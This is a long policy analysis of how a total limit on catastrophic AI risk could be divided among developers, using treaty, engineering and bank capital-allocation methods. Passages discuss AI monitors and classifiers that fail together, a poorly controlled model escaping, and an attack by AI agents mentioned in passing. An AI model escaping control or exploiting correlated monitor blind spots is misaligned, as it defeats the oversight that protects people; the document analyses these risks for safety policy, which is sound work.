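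A penalty for staying out of the agreement may have mattered most. The ozone treaty and ICCAT both restricted outsiders' access to buyers, whereas the main market penalty for mackerel falls on every country that fishes the stock. World Fishing's *ICES recommends huge quota cuts to Northeast Atlantic mackerel, blue whiting* reports that mackerel from the region lost its sustainability certification because the stock was overfished. Even a country that had kept to its fair share lost the label, so the penalty gave no single country a reason to limit its catch. With so few cases, nobody can measure how much each factor contributed, but the mackerel case shows that good science about the total is not enough.

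### How frontier AI compares

The best argument for copying the ozone treaty is that frontier AI has few producers and countries that stay out could face a strong penalty. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and two hostile governments have shared a limit for decades under the Barents Sea agreement. An agreement on AI could deny advanced chips to countries that don't join, as Article 4 of the ozone treaty denied them CFCs, and very few companies can make those chips. Governments could also start with modest cuts in an imperfect unit, such as hours of chip use, and tighten them by adjustment as they learned more. The ozone treaty began with a 50% cut and later moved to a complete phase-out.

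The analogy is much weaker on substitutes and measurement. A refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold, but a developer that gives up a more capable model loses the product it wanted to sell, and its government may lose a military advantage. AI risk also doesn't collect anywhere that outsiders can sample, as CFCs do in the atmosphere. Satellites can spot large data centres, and chip sales and electricity use give some idea of total computing power, but none of these shows what the chips are doing or how dangerous the result is. A five-year delay in catching a cheat was tolerable for CFC-11 because the damage built up slowly, but one hidden training run could cause a disaster in well under five years. Threatening to withhold chips would also do little to restrain the United States, which already controls much of the supply, or a country that had stockpiled enough.

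Dividing a limit on AI risk currently looks more like dividing the mackerel catch. If negotiators based shares on present computing power, every company and country that expected a deal would have a reason to build data centres first, just as fishing nations built up their catches. Using a past year as the baseline would remove that incentive. But frontier AI has grown so fast that even a baseline two or three years old would give today's newcomers almost nothing, and they would have as little reason to accept it as Iceland had.

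## When developers' risks do not simply add up

Suppose governments did agree on shares, and five developers each received 0.2% of a total limit of 1% a year. The fifth condition would still have to hold: if every developer keeps to its share, the total must stay within 1%. People often say that this requires the developers' risks to be independent, but that word covers three different things:

- Correlation: catastrophes tend to happen in the same years.
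- Common-cause failure: several safeguards fail together for one shared reason.
- Interaction: one developer's conduct changes the probability that another causes a catastrophe.

### Why correlation leaves the limit intact

If five developers each have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe next year, then each developer causes a catastrophe in 20 of 10,000 possible versions of the year. If no version has catastrophes from more than one developer, 100 versions contain a catastrophe, or 1%. Any overlap makes the number smaller, because a version with several catastrophes counts only once. The chance of at least one catastrophe therefore cannot exceed the sum of the developers' separate chances, a limit mathematicians call the union bound.

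| How the five developers' catastrophes are related | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of three or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same year | 1% | 0% |
| Independent | 0.996% | 0.000008% |
| Always in the same year | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A regulator that only wants to limit the chance of at least one catastrophe can therefore ignore correlation, which, if anything, makes that chance lower than the sum of the developers' individual risks.

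The last column shows that the chance of three or more catastrophes in one year rises from about 8 in 100 million if they are independent to 1 in 500 if they always coincide. This matters when disasters make one another worse. Suppose one AI-assisted attack on a power grid kills 1,000 people, but five at once kill 50,000 because no region can spare repair crews for another. With independent attacks, the expected toll is about 10 deaths a year (5 × 0.2% × 1,000). If the attacks always coincide, it is 100 (0.2% × 50,000). Expected deaths are therefore ten times higher, even though the chance of a year with any attack is four fifths lower.

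Even so, the shares limit the chance of simultaneous catastrophes. The 10,000 versions of next year contain 100 catastrophes in total, so at most 33 versions, or 0.33%, can contain three or more. A regulator who considers that too high can set tighter shares or a separate limit for simultaneous harm.

### Safeguards that fail together

The union bound works only if the numbers in the sum are right. A developer will often justify a low number by pointing to several safeguards, each of which would have to fail. If two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous requests and their failures are independent, both miss the same request 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats the other one too:

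shared cause: 10% × 1% = 0.1%

separate causes: 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081%

both fail: 0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.108%

The pair fails almost eleven times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and process industries call the fraction of failures with a shared cause, here a tenth, the beta factor. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, they estimate it by scoring a checklist of questions about the system's design and operation. If the shared cause defeats every safeguard, adding a third hardly helps. Three independent safeguards would all fail once in a million requests, but with a beta factor of a tenth, they would still all fail on just over 0.1% of requests.

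A developer with a 0.2% share could badly underestimate its risk this way. If it expects 20 dangerous requests a year and multiplies by 0.01%, it gets 0.2% and appears to meet its share exactly. The true risk is about 2.2%, and if all five developers make the same mistake, their risks sum to about 11%.

Aircraft manufacturers have to show that failures are independent before multiplying their probabilities. The FAA lists possible shared causes to check for, including a sensor that feeds several systems, a lost power supply, leaking fluid, and errors in the original requirements. If a manufacturer can't validate a critical assumption, it should make its analysis more conservative or show that its conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to count its two safeguards as one that fails 1% of the time, unless it had evidence that they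 fail independently.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Many AI safeguards are themselves AI models, such as a classifier that screens requests or a monitor that reads what another model writes. Their beta factor depends partly on how often different models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But one model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions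 that both got wrong.

Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. Shared errors make one model a less reliable check on another. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because a grader that shares a mistake marks it as correct.

Trading decisions show a similar pattern. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value explained. The remaining behaviour was more alike in more capable pairs. A shared provider made no significant difference, though with only 21 pairs the study could easily have missed one. Ross and colleagues also give a formula for how much averaging over N models helps, where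 σ² is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour and ρ is the average correlation between models:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In their data, the variance for one model was 0.021, and averaging more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010.

Agreement between models can also be useful. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which prices followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. But when they gave every AI trader the same false commentary, saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors in all-AI markets reached five to seven times the baseline.

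*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The models are also old.

The most direct test of redundancy repeats an experiment from the 1980s. In the original, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs were very reliable individually, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave that specification to AI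 coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an entry test, and the researchers ran those programs on a million random inputs.

At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. The main cause was that many programs made the same geometry mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. In 121 of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. Compared with these results, a beta factor of a tenth looks optimistic. With a factor of a half, the two safeguards in the earlier example would fail together 0.5% of the time.

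Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average program failed about 173 times. Voting would probably help less against an attacker, who would search for inputs that defeat all three programs instead of choosing inputs at random.

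These studies count ordinary mistakes. They support treating separate AI safeguards as dependent until someone shows they are independent, but they don't provide a beta factor for two developers' defences against a dangerous request.

### Shared data, shared suppliers and copied models

Spiro suggests three reasons why rival companies' models make similar errors: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, and similar architectures. The study does not test which matters most. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that when shared errors come from the training sample, rerunning the same algorithm on that sample does little to reduce them, and more data is needed. A developer that wants a monitor whose errors differ from its model's may therefore need to train the monitor on different data.

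Shared suppliers are another possible common cause. Most frontier developers use Nvidia's chips, and several rent computing power from the same few cloud companies. A flaw in one supplier's product could expose several developers' models to theft at once. If each developer's risk estimate already includes that danger, the union bound still holds, but disasters become more likely to coincide.

Copying creates both common causes and interactions. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of another company's model. The new model can inherit the original's mistakes, and its developer gains abilities that it might not have reached alone. A thief who takes the model itself gets all its abilities and can run it without the original company's monitoring. If there is a 10% chance a year that someone steals a model, and a 2% chance that the thief then causes a catastrophe, the risk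 of a catastrophe from theft is 0.2% a year. Counting that risk against the original developer would use up its entire share, leaving none for the risk from serving its own customers.

### Racing

Competition can raise a developer's risk without anyone stealing or copying anything. If pressure from rivals leads all five developers to cut corners, and each one's risk rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

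1 − 0.995⁵ ≈ 2.5%

Nobody has changed a share, but the total is two and a half times the limit.

Formal work on this problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

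Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra ε of disaster risk in the 1 ÷ n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

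More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. With μ set at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances that the race ends in disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capabilities | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

These figures illustrate the race model and are not forecasts, since nobody knows μ or e for real companies. The effect of information complicates auditing, though, because publishing how much compute a company uses for research, or how well its language model predicts text, lets rivals see how close the race is. Publishing information about safeguards could have a different effect, but the race model doesn't include that, or a regulator that could enforce a minimum level of safety.

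*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model, in which companies racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. If more companies split the same pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Past a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

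In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when few companies are racing, it can also make AGI safer because they can put more of those resources into safety. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded race and increase it in a race between two or three companies.

Experimental evidence is more limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play an online racing game in pairs. In each round, a safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned players more right away, but they raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

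The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference, and players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, the best predictor was the rival's last move. When a player was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

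The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, but this link was only just statistically significant in the full analysis, and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first moves. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without competition. The penalty also fell only on the player who took the risk. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that unsafe conduct spreads from one competitor to another, which the models assume or predict.

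### When one developer makes another safer

Interactions can also lower risk. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one company convincingly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. A cautious government project could have a similar effect. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams can also lower risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 1.3% to 0.5%.

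Developers can also share defences. Suppose one of the five builds a tool for detecting attacks and gives it to the others, which lowers each of their risks from 0.2% to 0.15%. The sum falls by 0.2 percentage points, as much as if that developer had closed down. But its own recorded risk has not changed, so it gets no credit under additive shares. To give it credit, shares would have to be based on marginal contribution, meaning how much each developer changes the total.

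An incident at one company can make others more careful. Amodei, for example, cited the attack by OpenAI's agents when he argued for slower progress. Those companies can also fix the same weakness in their own systems if they learn enough about what went wrong. But a near miss doesn't reduce the reward for finishing first, so it may improve safeguards without slowing the race.

### What a safety margin can repair

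A safety margin can deal with common-cause failure because the worst case is known. Two safeguards can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails alone, so a regulator can use the more reliable one's failure rate and give no credit for the other. This may be very strict, but nobody needs to know the beta factor to do it.

Additive shares fail when developers' risks interact, and the effect of interaction on the total has no comparable upper limit. The union bound still applies to the developers' true risks, but each developer's risk now depends partly on what the others do. A developer can meet its share on the day of an inspection and exceed it a month later because of something a rival did. Inspectors then have to watch all the developers together, so dividing the limit loses its main advantage.

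To see why a margin is hard to set, take an invented rule. Each developer's risk is 0.2% a year, plus 0.15 percentage points for every point of risk that the others pose between them. With five developers, each ends up at 0.5%, because 0.2% + 0.15 × (4 × 0.5%) = 0.5%. Newcomers then add far more than their own 0.2%:

| Developers | Sum without interaction | Each developer's risk with interaction | Sum with interaction |
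|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 14% |

With eight developers, the rule has no stable answer, and the risks keep pushing one another up until something else stops them.

A regulator who knew the rule could fix the five-developer case by limiting each developer's risk, assessed as if it were the only developer, to 0.08%, or 0.4% in all. Interaction would raise each developer's risk to 0.2%, for a total of 1%. But if a sixth developer arrived and the regulator divided the same 0.4% six ways, the total would be 1.6%. With five developers and an interaction strength of 0.2 instead of 0.15, the total would be 2%. The racing models and the experiment suggest the direction of the effect, but they give no reliable value for its strength among real companies.

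Enforceable minimum safeguards would reduce the interaction between developers' risks, because a developer that falls behind could not respond by dropping them. A margin could then be smaller, but it would still have to allow for theft and copying, which can raise the total risk even when every developer keeps its safeguards.

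## Dividing non-additive risk by marginal contribution

Banks also have to divide a total that differs from the sum of its parts, though theirs is usually smaller than the sum. A bank holds capital to absorb losses. Its trading desk and mortgage business seldom have their worst years together, so the bank needs less capital than the two would need as separate companies. Managers want to charge each business for the capital it uses, so they have to decide how to divide the saving between the businesses.

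Suppose unit A's yearly result has a standard deviation of 3, in millions of dollars, and unit B's has a standard deviation of 4. Standard deviation measures how far results typically stray from their average, and this example treats it as the capital a business needs. If the correlation between the two results is 0.5, the figure for the whole bank is:

√(3² + 4² + 2 × 0.5 × 3 × 4) = √37 ≈ 6.08

The separate figures add up to 7, so assigning each unit its own figure would exceed the bank's total by about 0.9. A manager might instead compare the bank's figure with and without each unit. Without A, the bank's figure is 4, so A's share would be 2.08. Without B, it is 3, so B's share would be 3.08. These shares add up to about 0.9 less than the total. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) explains that the sum of with-and-without shares can never exceed the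 total if the risk measure is smooth, scales with size and rewards diversification.

### Euler's rule

Banks can close the gap by measuring the effect of a small change in a unit's size instead of its complete removal. Let f(u₁, …, uₙ) be the bank's risk when unit i is uᵢ times its present size. Multiplying every unit's size by t must also multiply the risk by t:

f(tu₁, …, tuₙ) = t × f(u₁, …, uₙ)

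Differentiating both sides with respect to t and then setting t to 1 gives a theorem named after the mathematician Leonhard Euler:

u₁ × ∂f/∂u₁ + … + uₙ × ∂f/∂uₙ = f(u₁, …, uₙ)

Here ∂f/∂uᵢ is the rate at which total risk rises as unit i grows. Every u equals 1 at the units' present sizes, so these rates add up to the bank's total risk. Euler allocation uses each unit's rate as its share.

For standard deviation, write Xᵢ for unit i's result, X for the bank's total result and σ(X) for the standard deviation of that total. The risk is then the square root of a sum of covariances, which measure how far results move together:

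f = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ × uⱼ × cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ))

Differentiating this at present sizes gives unit i's share:

∂f/∂uᵢ = cov(Xᵢ, X) ÷ σ(X)

In the example, A's covariance with the total is its variance of 9 plus its covariance with B, which is 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6, for a total of 15. B's covariance with the total is 16 + 6 = 22.

A: 15 ÷ 6.08 ≈ 2.47

B: 22 ÷ 6.08 ≈ 3.62

Before rounding, the two shares add up to exactly √37.

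Standard deviation treats unexpected gains the same as unexpected losses, so banks often prefer expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. A unit's share is then its own average loss in those same cases. For example, suppose a bank simulates 1,000 possible years and picks out the ten in which it loses most. On average in those ten years, trading loses $70 million, mortgages lose $50 million and a hedging desk gains $20 million, so the bank loses $100 million. The units' shares are $70 million, $50 million and −$20 million. *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018) notes that negative shares can arise when parts of a portfolio hedge each other. A negative share makes sense as a credit for reducing the bank's need for capital, but it would be strange as a limit on a unit's risk.

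### Why banks like the rule, and what goes wrong

Tasche favours Euler's rule because managers can use it to identify correctly which business to expand. Suppose A earns $300,000 a year and B earns $420,000. Measured against their Euler shares, A returns 12.2% and B 11.6%, while the whole bank returns 11.8%. Growing A by 1% would therefore raise the bank's overall return on capital slightly, while growing B would lower it. Measured against their separate capital figures of $3 million and $4 million, A returns 10% and B 10.5%, which would wrongly favour B. Under mild technical conditions, only Euler's rule always sets shares that show correctly whether expanding a business would raise the bank's return.

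Another argument comes from game theory. Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, first argued for the properties that a fair division must have, then looked for a method that has them. Buch and Dorfleitner, in *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle*, restate his three conditions:

- No undercut: no group of units pays more than it would need as a separate company.
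- Symmetry: two units that add the same risk to every possible group of the others pay the same.
- Riskless allocation: a holding with a certain payoff reduces the capital charge by exactly that payoff.

A's share of 2.47 and B's of 3.62 are below their separate figures of 3 and 4, so neither has a reason to leave. Denault concluded that a method from game theory, which gives the same answer as Euler's rule when risk scales with size, meets all three conditions. Buch and Dorfleitner showed that Euler's rule generally fails the symmetry condition unless the risk measure gives no credit for diversification, though they found an exception for standard deviation when results average zero.

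The estimates can also be unstable. In the expected shortfall example, the shares depend on ten simulated years out of 1,000. If a fresh simulation replaced one of them with a year in which trading lost $200 million more, trading's share would rise by $20 million. Tasche cites a study that found such estimates "very volatile". Banks can reduce the problem by deliberately simulating more of the bad years, but only if their model of those years is right.

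A unit's share also depends on the rest of the bank. If the correlation between A and B rises from 0.5 to 0.9, A's share rises from 2.47 to 2.90, even if A's managers have changed nothing. If the bank had set A's limit at 2.47, A would now exceed it by 18%. Tasche reports one critic's objection that the rule does not fit the decentralised way large institutions manage risk.

Risk does not always grow in proportion to size, either. Boonen, Tsanakas and Wüthrich point out in *Capital allocation for portfolios with non-linear risk aggregation* (2016) that an insurer that doubles its number of policies does not need twice the capital, because separate customers' claims partly even out. For two lines of independent policies with variances of 9 and 16, the total standard deviation is √25 = 5. Each line's variance grows in proportion to its number of policies, so the slopes are 9 ÷ (2 × 5) = 0.9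 and 16 ÷ (2 × 5) = 1.6. They add up to 2.5, half the total.

Boonen and colleagues solve this by treating the insurer as if it changed its stake in each line, by selling a slice of every policy, instead of changing the number of policies. Risk then scales with size, and the shares are 1.8 and 3.2, which add to 5. They prove that, for risk measures such as standard deviation, these shares still give no part of the business a reason to leave, because holding a fraction of every policy is never riskier than holding that fraction of the policies in full.

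### Shapley shares for separate firms

After the 2008 financial crisis, economists tried to divide the risk of a financial system's collapse among its banks. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, used a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains from teamwork. Each member's share is the average amount it adds to the groups it could join, averaged first within each group size and then across sizes.

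In their example, three parties, A, B and C, each produce 4 units alone. A and B together produce 9, A and C produce 10, B and C produce 11, and all three produce 15. A's share is calculated as follows:

- alone: 4
- joining one other: 9 − 4 = 5 with B and 10 − 4 = 6 with C, or 5.5 on average
- joining both others: 15 − 11 = 4

(4 + 5.5 + 4) ÷ 3 = 4.5

The same steps give B 5 and C 5.5, so the shares add up to 15. For banks, each group's expected shortfall takes the place of its output. Unlike Euler's rule, the Shapley method does not require risk to scale with size, so it also suits things that are either present or absent, such as companies.

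Tarashev and colleagues applied this method to 20 large international institutions, using data from the end of 2007. They needed each institution's size, its probability of default, the fraction of its debts that creditors would lose, and its exposure to shocks that hit everyone. No single factor predicted the shares of risk well. The largest institution had the largest share, but one of the smallest had the fourth-largest, mainly because it was relatively likely to fail. In an invented system of ten banks that differed only in size, the largest bank was about five times as big as the smallest but had nearly ten times its share of the risk, which is a good argument for stricter rules on bigger banks.

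The researchers warned policymakers not to rely too heavily on exact figures, and suggested sorting institutions into a few broad groups instead.

Other versions apply to a disaster that either happens or doesn't. *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* (Garratt, Webber and Willison, 2012) defines a crisis as the point at which failed banks hold more than a set fraction of the system's assets. For each possible shock, the banks are ordered by when they would fail, and a bank's share is the fraction of shocks in which its failure tips the system into crisis. The original method treats every order as equally likely, but Garratt and colleagues use the banks' holdings and capital to rule some out. For instance, if two banks own the same assets, the one with less capital should fail first.

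Regulators adopted the idea of broad groups but not the Shapley calculation. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, scores banks on five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, links with other institutions, complexity and how hard they would be to replace. A bank that scores at least 130 points out of about 10,000 must hold extra capital, and the requirement rises in steps of 100 points. An example bank in the standard scores 283 and must hold an extra 1.5%. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that the latest annual list, in November 2026, put Industrial and Commercial Bank of China in the third-lowest group.

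The Committee considered using models of each bank's contribution to systemic risk, but thought these models were at "a very early stage of development" and might miss some of the ways a bank matters. Its scores measure how much damage a bank's failure would do and deliberately leave out how likely the failure is.

The scores also do not limit total risk. Each score measures one bank's portion of the total activity of the banks in the sample. If every bank doubled its derivatives trading, the scores would not change, although the system might be far more dangerous. Banking therefore has a method for dividing systemic risk and working rules for large banks, but the rules do not divide a fixed total.

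### Three dangerous developers

A 2026 forum debate about AI risk included an extreme case that is useful for testing these methods. One participant had argued that with three to ten leading developers, each one's contribution should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. A commenter replied with a hypothetical in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system decides the outcome, and each developer is equally likely to build it. That system has a 90% chance of killing everyone, but if it is safe, it prevents any dangerous system from following.

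The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, so the total risk is:

99.2% × 90% = 89.28%

With two developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%, and the risk is 86.4%. Removing one of the three developers therefore lowers the risk by only 2.88 percentage points. The three marginal contributions add up to 8.64 percentage points, less than a tenth of the total risk of 89.28%.

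The reason is that each developer would probably bring about the disaster even if the others stopped. The first developer to enter an empty field adds 72 points, the second adds 14.4 and the third adds 2.88. The Shapley method averages these, because each developer could have been first, second or third:

(72% + 14.4% + 2.88%) ÷ 3 = 29.76%

| Method | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Sum |
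|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each as if alone | 72% | 72% | 72% | 216% |
| With and without | 2.88% | 2.88% | 2.88% | 8.64% |
| Shapley, all orders equally likely | 29.76% | 29.76% | 29.76% | 89.28% |
| Shapley, A always ahead of B, and B of C | 72% | 14.4% | 2.88% | 89.28% |

The last row changes the example by applying Garratt and colleagues' idea of using only the orders that could happen. If A always gets the first chance to build the system, it bears most of the blame. Anyone assigning shares would therefore need to know who is leading the race, and developers would have a reason to dispute who that is.

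Euler's rule does not apply directly to a catastrophe that either happens or does not. Three chances of 80% cannot be doubled, because no probability can exceed 100%. Smaller increases don't raise the total proportionally either. Raising every developer's chance by a tenth, to 88%, raises the total by less than 1%. Multiplying each developer's 80% by the slope of the total with respect to that chance anyway gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.88%, the same as the with-and-without figure. A small increase in A's chance matters only in the 4% of cases where neither B nor C succeeds.

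At the levels of risk that a regulator would want to allow, this problem nearly disappears. Five independent developers at 0.2% each pose a total risk of 0.996%, and their with-and-without contributions add up to 0.992%. The total is almost equal to the 1% sum of their individual risks, so simple shares would do. The difficulty at those levels is interaction, which can make the contributions add up to more than the total. In the earlier invented example of developers that make one another more dangerous, a sixth developer raised the sum of their risks from 2.5% to 4.8%. Each of the six therefore has a with-and-without contribution of 2.3 points, and together these add up to 13.8%, nearly three times the actual risk.

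The right figure depends on the decision. If a government can close only one of the three developers in the forum example, 2.88 points is the right estimate of how much the total risk would fall. If A instead stays in the race and makes its system perfectly safe, the total falls by A's whole Shapley share, from 89.28% to 59.52%. That is lower than the 86.4% that would remain if A dropped out, so on these assumptions a safe developer, like the bank's hedging desk, should get a negative share. Some people make roughly this argument for working at a careful AI company. The argument depends heavily on the first safe system being able to stop all later dangerous ones.

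However, the with-and-without figure fails as a limit here. If no developer were allowed to add more than 3 percentage points to the risk from everyone else, all three would comply, and humanity would still have an 89% chance of dying.

### Marginal risk in AI companies' policies

Several AI companies have adopted rules that resemble this one. They judge a model partly by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to a baseline such as a world without AI models or the models available in a particular year. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider this generally sensible because it shows how much a model increases risk. They also note that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk. However, they are concerned about companies that use competitors' latest models as the baseline.

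By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of them referred to this kind of comparison, openly or by implication:

| Company | What its policy said as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
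| Google DeepMind | Might adjust security levels if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

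OpenAI's fixed baseline prevents a rival's release from changing the grade of OpenAI's model, but under this clause the release can still change the safeguards that OpenAI requires for that grade.

Misuse illustrates the argument for these clauses most clearly. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model inconvenience honest customers and may not save anyone. Google DeepMind's policy said that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Cost is another reason for the clauses, although none of the frameworks mentions it. A company that pays for safeguards its competitors skip may lose business to them, which would give less careful companies more of the market.

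Some of the clauses have conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

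Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make the comparison reliably. A company would have to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, but some safeguards are secret. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it was unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

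For misuse, lowering safeguards leaves total risk unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because one model may be good at a step where the other is weak. The first two may also fail. For example, an attacker who has heard only of the most famous chatbot will try that one, so weakening its safeguards adds a risk that an obscure unprotected model did not pose.

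The argument is weaker still for accidents and loss of control. If one careless company's chatbot gives some users harmful medical advice, a second careless company's chatbot harms more people. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%. A rival's recklessness barely reduces the risk a company adds, so it gives the company no reason to be less careful.

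Even perfectly accurate comparisons could let the total climb. Suppose a company may release a model if it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk that already exists. Five companies release four models each in a year, and every model adds exactly 0.1 points:

5 × 4 × 0.1 = 2 percentage points

Every release complies, and next year's comparisons start from the higher level. A company can also split a 0.3-point increase into three smaller releases. Williams and colleagues call this gradual rise a "boiling frog" dynamic. Standards can also fall suddenly if one company drops its safeguards and several others use that to justify lowering theirs.

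OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival keeps it from leading such a fall but lets it follow one. If the least careful company weakens its safeguards every year, OpenAI could weaken its own each time without breaking its promise.

Other industries rarely allow this. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulation also compares systems, but requires a new one to be at least as safe as the best existing ones.

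Some courts also reject the excuse that others would have caused the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. If any one mine had protected him, he would still have become ill, so comparing the outcome with and without each mine gives every mine a contribution of zero. The Shapley method would give each a fifth of the responsibility. Courts in some jurisdictions can hold all five liable, and AI companies that weaken a safeguard after recognising the danger may face a similar claim.

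Marginal risk is still useful. A company deciding how to spend its next million dollars on safety can use it to find where the money would reduce harm most. But a small marginal risk does not prove that the total risk is acceptable. A regulator could let companies use marginal risk to choose between safeguards, while setting a minimum standard that does not fall because of what competitors do.

### What the banking method requires

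Euler and Shapley shares both need a joint loss model, which describes how everyone's losses occur together. A bank can build one from years of prices and defaults, although its estimates of the worst cases are unreliable. For AI, experts struggle to estimate even one company's risk. Shapley shares for twelve developers would require a risk figure for each of 4,095 possible groups, including hypothetical cases in which only two or three of the companies exist. Tarashev and colleagues could calculate such figures for banks because they had a formula for how banks fail together, but nobody has an equivalent formula for AI developers.

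The bank also has one owner. Its board can inspect every unit's accounts, move capital between units and close one that costs too much. The bank saves by diversifying because one unit's profit can cover another's loss. AI developers have separate owners, and a good year at one does not repair a catastrophe caused by another. A government could assign shares as the board does, but it could not make good outcomes offset bad ones.

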